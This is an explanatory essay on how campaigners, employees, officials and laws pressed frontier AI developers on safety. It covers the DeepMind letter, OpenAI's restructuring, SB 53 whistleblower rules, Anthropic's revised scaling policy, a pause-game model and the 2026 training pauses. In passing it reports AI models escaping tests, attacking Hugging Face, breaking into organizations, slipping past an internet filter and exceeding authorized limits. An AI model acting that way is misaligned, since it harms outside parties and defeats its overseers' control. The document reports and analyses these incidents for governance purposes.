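PauseAI volunteers emailed members of parliament asking them to sign PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), addressed to the head of Google DeepMind and published on August 29. The letter repeated the three demands and called the release "a troubling breach of trust". The press counted 60 signatories, and the published list now has 63. Only 14 of them sit in the House of Commons. The others, including two bishops, sit in the House of Lords or in the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. Their names drew press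 coverage, but none of them could order Google to act, and Britain had no law requiring the report.

Google denied the charge. A spokesperson said the company was fulfilling its public commitments and that Britain's AI Security Institute had tested Gemini 2.5 (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). Google also told TIME that the outside testers included Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, and that the institute had received the model only after its public release.

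Those answers are the clearest gain from the campaign. Google had avoided the question in April, but answered it when a magazine asked about a letter making that demand. However, it answered for only one model, and through a spokesperson. The replies that TIME and Nolan report contain no timeline for future reports and no new definition of deployment.

### Whether later reports came on time

Google's record after the protest looks better. The card for its next notable release, Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card*, is dated August 1, 2025, the day the model came out and four weeks before the letter. Google released Gemini 3 Pro on November 18, according to Epoch AI's *Gemini 3 Pro*. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) dates both the card and the model to November. Google published a separate document on severe risks the same month, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety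 Framework Report* (2025). Neither document gives an exact day, so Google may have published them on the day of the release and was at most 12 days late.

Reports published on time can still lack detail. Google's February 2026 model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro only summarized the framework tests. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* that Google claimed impressive results in some areas without giving the details. It's hard to check whether the cards for more recent models were on time, because Google DeepMind's *Model cards* shows only when Google last changed each card, which for Gemini 4 Argon was October 13, 2026.

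Campaigners deserve only part of the credit for this improvement. Google had promised a report before PauseAI called its protest, and it published the first card and the results on dangerous capabilities by the end of April. Any outside pressure that hastened them came from reporters and policy experts. By the time Gemini 3 Pro came out, Google also had a legal reason to publish on time, because California had passed SB 53, which would require a report with each new frontier model from January 2026.

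### Shareholders who cannot win

Unlike the British signatories, shareholders of Alphabet, Google's parent company, can formally vote on proposals. In 2024, the investment firm Arjuna Capital proposed that Alphabet report on the risk that its generative AI would create or spread misinformation. The board opposed the proposal, which received less than a fifth of the votes.

Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold shares that carry ten votes each and together control slightly more than half of all votes, so a proposal they oppose fails even if every other shareholder supports it. The low total understates the dissent, because 18 percent of all votes would be more than a third of those the founders don't hold. Such proposals are also usually advisory, so a board could ignore one that passed. A large vote from outside shareholders can embarrass managers and show them what big investors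 think, but it cannot make them publish a safety report.

### OpenAI and the law of charities

OpenAI's opponents had more leverage, because two state officials could try to stop the restructuring it wanted. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose stated purpose was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people at most work) benefits all of humanity. From 2019, the nonprofit controlled a for-profit subsidiary that could pay investors only a capped return. In December 2024, OpenAI proposed to turn the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must balance its shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. The new company would run the business, and the nonprofit would give up control but receive shares and spend the proceeds on charitable work.

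A charity's directors must use its assets for its stated purpose. A charity has no owners who could sue if the directors sold those assets for too little, so the law makes the state attorney general responsible for doing so. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had authority over OpenAI because it was incorporated there, and California's, Rob Bonta, had authority because it operated and held assets there. The nonprofit's assets included control of the company. Either official could have gone to court to block the restructuring. Even a suit that OpenAI eventually won could have cost it billions of dollars, because SoftBank, its largest new investor, could cut its investment by that much if the restructuring was not complete by the end of 2025.

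In April 2025, a coalition of more than 50 California nonprofits, charitable foundations and labor groups asked Bonta to protect the charity's assets by establishing their value and keeping them under independent control. That month, a second group, including former OpenAI employees, law professors and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed an open letter titled *Not For Private Gain*. They asked both attorneys general to stop the restructuring and keep the nonprofit in control. They argued that this control was the public's main protection if profit and safety came into conflict.

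The Midas Project also pressed for scrutiny of what appears to be the same conversion. Its founder, Johnston, asked supporters for short letters about it. He did not expect anyone to block the conversion, but he thought close attention might significantly change the deal.

He was roughly right. On May 5, 2025, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control, and said it had decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking with the two attorneys general. The restructuring went ahead on October 28. Jennings said in a statement that she did not object, and Bonta signed a memorandum of understanding with the company. Investors received ordinary shares without the old cap on returns. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, got about a quarter of the shares and the power to appoint and remove the company's directors.

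OpenAI accepted several terms on safety. When the company's directors decide a safety or security question, they may consider only the mission and must disregard shareholders' financial interests. The Safety and Security Committee remains part of the foundation and can require safeguards or halt a model's release, even if OpenAI's own framework would allow it. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits on the foundation's board but may only observe the company's board meetings.

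### Who can enforce the terms

The committee can halt a release without going to court, which makes its power the strongest term on paper, but nobody outside OpenAI can force it to act. The foundation can replace company directors who ignore the mission. If the foundation fails in its duties, the attorneys general can sue under charity law. The campaigners cannot, because members of the public generally have no right to enforce a charity's purpose. Delaware law also lets shareholders who own at least 2 percent of a public benefit corporation sue over how its directors balance profit and purpose. The foundation and Microsoft own enough to sue, but a shareholder that profits from fast releases has little reason to.

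The terms also differ in how easily anyone could prove a breach. An attorney general can find out whether the committee exists and whether its chair has joined the company's board. Proving that directors considered revenue when they approved a release is much harder, because they can almost always give a reason based on the mission. For example, an OpenAI director might sincerely believe that a rival's less careful model would do more harm if OpenAI waited.

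Critics focused on who would hold these powers. Public Citizen, a consumer group that had pressed Bonta to act since early 2024, argued that the nonprofit's control would exist mostly in name. When the restructuring closed, every director of the foundation except Kolter also sat on the company's board. If the foundation used its power to dismiss the company's directors, it would mostly be dismissing its own. This objection seems stronger than the complaint that the terms are vague, because even a clear power to stop a release is worth little if the people who hold it are also responsible for the company's growth.

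OpenAI's defenders can reply that the critics got much of what they asked for. The original plan would have ended the nonprofit's control, but the final one kept it. The committee can also go beyond the company's framework, a power missing from the Seoul text, which lets each company judge its own thresholds.

### What an official adds

The only term in the deterrence condition that Google's critics could influence was r, the company's expected loss of reputation and business. They also had to persuade people that Google had broken its word, which Google could deny. OpenAI's critics had to persuade two officials that the plan might misuse a charity's assets, but did not have to prove a past breach. Until those officials were satisfied, OpenAI risked a delay, and a press statement could not remove that risk.

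OpenAI's May announcement is unusually direct evidence that this pressure worked, because companies seldom say that they reversed a plan after talking to regulators and critics. It does not show how much each source of pressure contributed. Both attorneys general were already looking into the restructuring before the April letters, and Elon Musk, a co-founder, was suing to stop it. The campaigners supplied legal arguments, former employees willing to speak, and an audience that would notice if the officials approved the plan quietly. But they had no power to block the deal themselves, and the attorneys general might have secured similar terms without them.

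During its litigation with Musk, OpenAI also served subpoenas on several nonprofit critics, including The Midas Project and Encode. OpenAI said it wanted to learn whether Musk was behind the groups, and they said he was not. Answering a subpoena can take up a large part of the time and money of a group with a handful of staff.

The committee had held its new powers for about nine months when OpenAI's models broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face. Its power to halt a release could not prevent the attack, because the models had not yet been released. Bonta, who had accepted the restructuring on those terms, later sued OpenAI over the attack.

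## Pressure from employees: the right to warn and the letter on pacing

OpenAI's outside critics had to rely on public filings and press reports, but employees can see whether a company ran a safety test before a launch, what the results were, and who argued for waiting. Employees are also hard to replace, because few people have trained a frontier model and competitors are eager to hire those who have.

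Pressure from employees can be powerful, but it doesn't always favor safety. In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board, whose job was to put the mission ahead of profit, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. Many of the employees held shares that they expected to sell soon at a high price.

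### The price of criticizing OpenAI

A company can use contracts to keep its employees quiet. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI was asking departing employees to promise never to criticize it, and that those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign and put nearly $2 million at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

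OpenAI backed down within days. Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to people's equity. The company told former employees that it would not take their shares, and it released most of them from the promise not to criticize it. Google took five months to answer its critics in full, but OpenAI had more reason to hurry, because dropping the clause did not delay any product and anyone considering a job there would want to know whether they could keep the shares they were offered.

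In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six of the 13 signed anonymously. They complained that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns". As Sayidali and colleagues explain, ordinary whistleblower laws did not help, because they protect people who report violations of the law and the dangers these employees feared were not yet illegal. The signers asked frontier developers for four promises:

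- not to make or enforce agreements that bar criticism about risks, or punish critics by withholding equity they have earned
- to create an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organization
- to support a culture of open criticism, in which staff can discuss risks publicly as long as they protect trade secrets
- not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed

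Of the signers' requests, companies did the most to meet the one against agreements that bar criticism. OpenAI had already dropped its non-disparagement clause, and Anthropic wrote into its October 2024 safety framework that it would not use such clauses to discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly. Both companies set up anonymous internal channels, but the signers had wanted a channel that also reached regulators and an independent organization. OpenAI published its full whistleblowing policy, and in summer 2025 the Future of Life Institute found that none of the other six companies it graded had done so. Google DeepMind is not known to have made a comparable set of promises.

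An outsider can hardly check whether a company has a culture of open criticism. No developer is known to have promised to tolerate employees publishing confidential information. That promise would be the biggest concession for a company, because it would let an employee decide when the company's own channels had failed.

### Whom California protects

The letter also reached lawmakers. A draft report by experts advising California's governor cited it in 2025, according to CalMatters, a nonprofit news outlet. That year, a California Assembly analysis of SB 53 described protections for employees and contractors of large developers.

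The final version was narrower. According to the San Francisco Public Press' *California’s New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's sponsor, made or accepted amendments while bargaining with industry in the last weeks before passage. The amendments restricted who qualified for protection and what problems they could report. The Public Press presents this as a retreat from the experts' advice to protect contractors and third parties as well as employees. But the AI Whistleblower Initiative, which criticized the experts for asking too little, quotes passages in which the experts treat the coverage of contractors as an open question.

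The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) gives the broadest protection to "covered employees", those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". A frontier developer may not use contracts to stop these employees from reporting a violation of SB 53 or a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, or retaliate against them for doing so. The employees must have reasonable cause to believe what they report. They can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or another covered employee with authority to investigate.

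Other employees also gained some protection. An older California law already protected any employee who reported a violation of law to a government agency or a superior. SB 53 makes it a violation for a large developer to ignore its own safety framework or make misleading claims about following it, so any employee who reports either is now protected. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* counts this wider range of reportable problems as the new law's major success.

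If a company skips a cyberattack test that its framework requires, an engineer on an unrelated team can report this to the attorney general with legal protection. If the company runs the test but the engineer thinks its safeguards are too weak, there may be no violation to report, and SB 53 protects the engineer only if managing such risks is part of the job. A contractor hired to run the test would probably have no protection in either case, although the Institute for Law & AI notes that someone working full-time for one company on a long contract might persuade a court to treat them as an employee.

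For SB 53 to protect an employee who reports a danger that breaks no law, the danger must also threaten more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. New York's general whistleblower law, by contrast, covers significant harm to even one person. Suppose a member of OpenAI's safety staff had warned in June 2026 that models could break out of their testing environment. Unless OpenAI was also violating the law, SB 53 would have protected the warning only if the employee reasonably believed that an escape could do harm above one of those thresholds. Few people could estimate the harm in advance, and the Institute for Law & AI worries that this uncertainty will keep potential whistleblowers quiet.

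### What a whistleblower can win

Employees who sue over retaliation must show that their report more likely than not contributed to the company's decision. The company then has to prove, by the stricter standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have made the same decision without the report. A court can order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues, and to pay the employee's legal fees if the employee wins.

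In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a risky product launch and raised concerns about child safety, according to Sayidali and colleagues. OpenAI said the firing was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right, so the burden of proof matters. SB 53 would make the company prove its explanation once an employee had shown that a protected report contributed to the firing, but a warning about child safety would probably not be a protected report unless it also revealed a violation of law.

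The state can fine an employer that retaliates up to $10,000 per violation, one hundredth of SB 53's maximum for breaking a safety framework. A company might gladly pay that to get rid of a persistent critic, so the larger threat is a private lawsuit. The Institute for Law & AI expects whistleblowers who sue to be entitled to damages. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, objects that SB 53 provides for neither compensatory nor punitive damages and predicts more litigation over what employees can recover. SB 53 leaves remedies under other laws available, but an employee deciding whether to risk a career would want to know more clearly what they could recover.

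Large developers must also give covered employees a way to report concerns to the company anonymously. The company has to send the employee monthly updates on its investigation and share the reports with its officers and directors every quarter, leaving out anyone the employee has accused. This meets part of the 2024 demand for an anonymous channel. But when only a few people know about a problem, managers may be able to guess who reported it, and SB 53 doesn't explicitly stop them from trying.

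SB 53 does not expressly protect people who warn the public, even when danger is imminent. It bans contracts only if they block reports to the authorities or within the company. So a developer could still ask departing staff not to criticize it publicly without breaking this part of the law, although OpenAI stopped doing this under public pressure.

Even a protected report may not result in any action. The Institute for Law & AI points out that the attorney general has no clear mandate to step in if a danger breaks no law. The public cannot yet tell how often employees have used their new rights, because the requirement that the attorney general publish anonymized information about their reports every year only starts in 2027.

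### Proposals to widen the protection

A federal bill would cover more people and more kinds of danger. Senator Chuck Grassley, the Republican chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with bipartisan support. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) explains that the bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors. It would cover reports of violations of federal law, security flaws that might let outsiders steal AI technology, and a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger to public safety. The bill would help employees who see a serious risk that California's casualty threshold excludes.

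In late September 2026, Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. The bill was still pending in early November.

California may extend its own law sooner. On November 18, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations from a state agency and four outside experts. The recommendations would extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees, according to CalMatters. Developers often hire contractors to red-team models, so the change would protect some of the people most likely to find a dangerous flaw. Former employees would no longer have to rely on a law written mainly for current employees.

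Legislators can introduce bills when they return on December 7, but whistleblowers may not be their priority. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) gives top priority to emergency shutdown powers, state safety standards and independent oversight. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown authority.

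### A thousand signatures for a slower pace

On July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face, staff at frontier AI companies published the next major employee letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then improve faster than people could understand or control it. They directed their request to the US government rather than their employers, asking it to back international work on the technology and institutions that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier" of this kind of research.

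The letter had 1,134 signers on the first day (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and 1,224 by the next day (Zvi Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*). The Indian Express' *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter calling for mechanisms to pace AI* names seven of their employers, including Microsoft and Mistral, and the letter's website shows at least one more, Inherent. Senior leaders also signed, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

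The letter drew many signatures partly because its request was modest: it asked the government to prepare for a slowdown without demanding one now. Mowshowitz praises the organizers for this choice, because people could sign without agreeing on how great the danger is or when to act. Encode, one of two nonprofits that helped organize the letter, had also backed SB 53.

The signers' comments show that they did not have to agree on much. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI wrote that he didn't know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred having a plan to panicking in a crisis. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* cites such comments as evidence that signing did not mean agreement.

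The signers also can't be assumed to represent their colleagues, because they chose to sign. They are a tiny share of the combined workforce of companies as large as Google and Microsoft, though most people there don't work on frontier models. Junior employees may also have found it easier to sign a letter that their bosses supported. The list is better evidence that people at the top of several companies are concerned about automated research than that most employees are.

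Employees who own shares in their company have a reason to play down its dangers, so a warning from them is more believable. But signing the letter was a much weaker test of their sincerity than the exit agreement was of Kokotajlo's. A slowdown that applied to every company might cost shareholders little, and could even protect the leading companies from competitors trying to catch up.

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the idea. OpenAI said it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government, and Anthropic welcomed the "broad agreement" (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*). Meta declined to comment, and Google did not respond immediately. Neither endorsement included a date, a budget or a limit on the company's own research, so it would be hard to show that either company had broken its word.

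Still, the signers had a reason to address the government. A company that slows down alone may lose customers and staff to its competitors. If every competitor has to slow down too, that risk falls, and companies may accept a limit that none of them would adopt alone. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who now works at Thinking Machines, wanted the companies to start designing mechanisms for such a limit before the government got involved. Doing so would have tested their support better than a press statement.

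### Resigning in public

Six weeks later, on September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic and the industry. Coxon, 27, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote.

He thought the companies' safety work was inadequate under competitive pressure, because researchers who see the dangers carry on, believing that a rival will move faster if they stop (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). He did not accuse either company of faking that work. In an interview with the Wall Street Journal, he called for government intervention or an industry-wide slowdown, according to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*.

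The next day, Evan Hubinger, the head of alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was "correct". He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for keeping superintelligent AI under control and was "not clearly on track" to find one. This is one person's estimate, but a company can't easily dismiss it as a critic's exaggeration when it comes from the person who leads the work. His statement also suggests that at least some senior staff at Anthropic can criticize the company openly, as the Right to Warn signers had wanted.

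It is harder to show that the resignation changed what Anthropic does. Amodei published an essay calling for a slower pace four days later, but he had already signed the July letter, and no known evidence connects the essay to Coxon. According to Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*, Coxon acknowledged that his departure would not slow the race and hoped only to add another insider's voice. Hubinger shared Coxon's view of the danger but stayed at Anthropic. Anthropic can replace one researcher much more easily than OpenAI could have replaced 700.

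## Anthropic's withdrawn promise to pause

Anthropic, the company Coxon left, had promised in a published policy from September 2023 to halt training or withhold a model whenever its safeguards fell short of what the model could do, even if it had to act alone. It withdrew that promise in February 2026. Both SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute ranked Anthropic first, so if it could not keep such a promise voluntarily, other developers probably won't either.

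### What Anthropic promised in 2023

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels, based loosely on the US government's levels for handling dangerous biological materials. Models at the time were at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, compared with search engines and textbooks, or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help. Anthropic used "catastrophe" to mean something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

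Each level had its own safeguards. Anthropic had to have security measures against theft in place before it trained a model at that level, and measures against misuse in place before anyone used the model. If it became able to build a model before it could meet the requirements for that model's level, it would pause.

Anthropic would test for the next level every three months, and each time a model's effective compute (training computation, adjusted for better methods) grew fourfold. It aimed to make the tests sensitive enough to give a warning while the model was still at least a sixfold increase in effective compute away from being dangerous. With a test at every fourfold increase, the warning should come before the model reached that point. If a model triggered the warning and the security measures weren't ready, Anthropic would stop training and check whether the test had been too cautious.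 If it hadn't, training would stay paused until the measures were in place. If the model was already dangerous, Anthropic would lock down the weights and its executives would consider deleting them.

The company also promised to manage its finances so it could afford a pause. It added in a footnote that if other companies' models pose a catastrophic risk, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to."

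Anthropic could get out of the policy's commitments in two ways, and eventually used the second. In an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state scaling AI recklessly toward catastrophe, it could loosen its rules after consulting governments, and would explain its decision publicly as far as possible. The board could also amend the policy at any time after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose Anthropic's directors.

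Anthropic had loosened smaller rules before it withdrew the promise. In its log of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) records that in October 2024 it admitted finishing a round of tests three days late and running some tests without basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. It then lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six. In May 2025, the month it first activated level 3 safeguards, it narrowed the security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. But that month's version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still opened with a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

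### What version 3.0 put in its place

The third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on February 24, 2026. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic now places the conditions for keeping catastrophic risk low among its recommendations for the industry, and wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

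| Situation | Policy of 2023 | Policy of February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards fall short of a model's abilities | Stop training or delay release | Publish the remaining risk and explain whether the benefits justify it |
| Rivals are less careful | No excuse, except in an extreme emergency | May help justify going ahead, with approval from the board and the trust |
| Safeguards for future models | Specific measures, which Anthropic would define before reaching each level | Public goals, which Anthropic can change and grades itself on |

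Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its public models and any internal ones that pose significant extra risk. An outside reviewer must examine the report only if it covers a model that could produce two years' worth of recent AI progress in one year and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that readers can't judge its conclusions. About once a year, another outsider checks whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures.

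In an appendix, Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will wait until it can match them. It makes no promise for the more likely situation, in which several companies are closely matched and at least one is careless. In an April update, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, which it could do without a policy.

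The new version is easier to check in one respect, because anyone can see whether a report came out on time. But like the frameworks that say "may consider", it lets Anthropic go ahead with a poorly safeguarded model without breaching the policy, as long as the company discloses the risk and defends the decision.

### Anthropic's reasons and the critics' reply

Anthropic justified the change by citing a collective action problem. It argued that if a careful company paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. It conceded that this situation had not yet arisen. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to TIME's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026).

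In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) also blamed the thresholds. It had expected a model to cross them clearly, which would have given it evidence to show governments. Instead, its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't argue that the risk is low, but those tests don't prove that the risk is high. By the time longer studies finish, better models are out. Meanwhile, the federal government had moved toward promoting AI, and some of the safeguards Anthropic expected to need looked impossible for one company to put in place alone. Anthropic cites the research organization RAND, which found that security against the most capable states is "currently not possible".

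Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic, has also given a less flattering reason for it. Declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold would have forced a pause, so he felt enormous pressure to conclude that models had not crossed it. He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable judgments, but he wanted to remove the pressure. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic had noted in its log that it was becoming harder and more subjective to rule out that a model had crossed one threshold for automated AI research.

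Critics reply that a promise to stop is only useful if it holds when stopping is expensive. They argue that Anthropic set the rule in advance because it knew commercial pressure would later distort its judgment, then dropped the rule when the pressure came. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, wrote in a comment on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company "to a mast", a reference to Ulysses, who had himself tied up before he heard the Sirens. Habryka accepts that the text always allowed revisions, but he calls this one a broken promise because people had relied on what the staff told them. Anthropic had encouraged that reading. Its *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement that followed the first policy, called the pause commitment perhaps "the most notable aspect".

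The critics also dispute that the political climate is beyond Anthropic's control. They argue that legislators might take the danger more seriously if a leading developer paused and explained why. Karnofsky expects that a lone pause would instead make Anthropic look deluded and help its rivals raise money and recruit. No leading developer has tried a long pause, so neither side has direct evidence.

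Researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI take a position in between. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, they prefer honesty about constraints to commitments that a company won't keep, but they worry that others will use the change as an excuse. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's essay *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, some outsiders now consider all such commitments worthless. But OpenAI had already given itself room to respond to careless rivals in April 2025, so Anthropic can't have caused all of the industry's retreat from such promises.

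### Why two companies race

Anthropic's argument resembles the prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory. Suppose two companies must each decide whether to pause or race without knowing what the other will do. In the table, company A's payoff comes first and company B's second. The numbers are invented, and higher is better.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
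| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B pauses, A gets 3 by pausing and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by pausing and 1 by racing. A gains one point by racing in either case, so it races even if it is certain that B will pause. B faces the same choice, so both race and get 1, when they could have had 3 each by both pausing.

A penalty changes this if the expected fine, p × F in the deterrence condition, is more than the one point a company gains by racing. Suppose the fine is 4 points and a company that races has a one-half chance of paying it. The expected fine is then 2 points, so racing brings 2 on average if the rival pauses and −1 if the rival races. Pausing still brings 3 and 0 in those two cases, so both companies pause.

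The penalty has to apply to both companies. If only A faces it, A pauses while B races, which is the worst result for A. Anthropic put itself in roughly A's position in 2023 with its promise to pause, because breaking the promise would damage its reputation. In its collective-action argument, Anthropic is complaining about the result.

The companies could also agree that each will pause as long as an inspector confirms that the other has. If the inspector always catches cheating at once and the agreement then ends, neither company can race while the other stands still. They can only pause together for 3 or race together for 1. A less reliable inspector may be enough. Let d be the chance that the inspector catches a cheat before it gains a lead. The cheat gets 4 if it escapes and 1 if it doesn't, for an average of

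4(1 − d) + 1d = 4 − 3d

This is less than 3 when d is more than one third. The inspector can therefore miss a good deal of cheating, but has to find the rest early, because discovering a secret training run a year later would not take away the lead it gave.

The result changes if A values pausing even when it pauses alone, perhaps because it thinks training without adequate safeguards is wrong. If this adds 2 points to pausing, A gets 5 for pausing and 4 for racing when B pauses, and 2 for pausing and 1 for racing when B races. A therefore pauses whatever B does, without needing an outside rule. B still races because its payoffs haven't changed. The 2023 policy reads like the promise of a company with A's values. Much of the disagreement between Anthropic and its critics is over whether a lone pause has this added value. By 2026, Anthropic believed that pausing alone might leave the world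 less safe, while its critics thought it could do good.

The appendix to version 3.0 is consistent with the preferences of a company that won't pause alone but would rather pause together than win. If racing past a paused rival were worth only 2 to A, it would pause whenever it was confident that B would too. Fines might then be unnecessary, but A would need good evidence that B would pause.

A real race has more than two companies, and they don't all want the same thing. Karnofsky rejects the comparison with the prisoner's dilemma because he thinks some companies just behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. A company in third place might prefer a race to a joint pause that kept it there. Inspection alone would not persuade it to join the pause, and a penalty would probably be necessary.

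### The pauses of summer 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their work in the summer of 2026, much of it reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and learns from a score. The dates and scope of these stoppages come mainly from the companies' own posts, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), and from press reports.

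| Company | What it stopped | For how long | After what |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks, announced August 18 | Its models' attack on Hugging Face in July |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until August 28 | The same attack |
| Anthropic | Outside cyberattack evaluations and riskier reinforcement learning environments | Several weeks for the environments, disclosed August 31 | Break-ins by Claude models at three organizations during misconfigured tests |
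| OpenAI | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | No end date, announced by September 25 | An agent's escape past an internet filter on September 20 |

News reports linked OpenAI's September pause to different incidents. The Press Trust of India linked it to the agent that got past the filter and questioned an outside chatbot, while the Associated Press linked it to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits in internal tests.

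These pauses are consistent with the game. The companies had just seen their models break into other people's systems, so carrying on risked another attack, lawsuits and new laws. That made racing worth less, at least until they had repaired their test environments. The August pauses were also short and partial. OpenAI restarted its largest run on August 28 and began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days later. The September pause was broader and presumably cost more, but it too followed an incident. The 2023 policy, by contrast, would have required Anthropic to stop when a test indicated danger, before any harm occurred.

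Outsiders could check very little of this. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research documented the Hugging Face incident and then began investigating Anthropic's. They were studying what the models had done. No outside body is known to have confirmed that the training runs stayed off, and a data center's electricity use would not show whether they had, because a company can use the same chips to serve customers.

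### Amodei's essay and the evaluators inside

Amodei called for a slower pace in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12. He proposed outside evaluators embedded in each company, coordination among companies on the pace of development, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. According to the news agency ANI, Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and pledged that OpenAI would admit evaluators too.

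A company can take that first step alone, because it would give up some secrecy but wouldn't have to delay a model. In the game, embedded evaluators raise d, the chance of catching a company that cheats. They don't create the joint rule, though, and neither company has committed to a limit that evaluators could check.

Anthropic wants evaluators to have access comparable to an employee's, so that they can watch training, question staff and see how the company builds and deploys its models. This could reveal more than testing the finished product. Alex Mallen of Redwood said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to learn much from test results beyond the specific settings tested. Checking whether a training run has stopped should be much easier than judging whether a model is safe, provided the evaluator can see the company's computing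 records.

In September, Anthropic named its first embedded evaluator, Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic will pay for the work, and it already runs a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic's own policy similarly bars reviewers of its Risk Reports from having conflicts of interest. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic's business, but it still has a reason to keep a partner happy. Anthropic is also discussing trials with nonprofits that would use their own funding.

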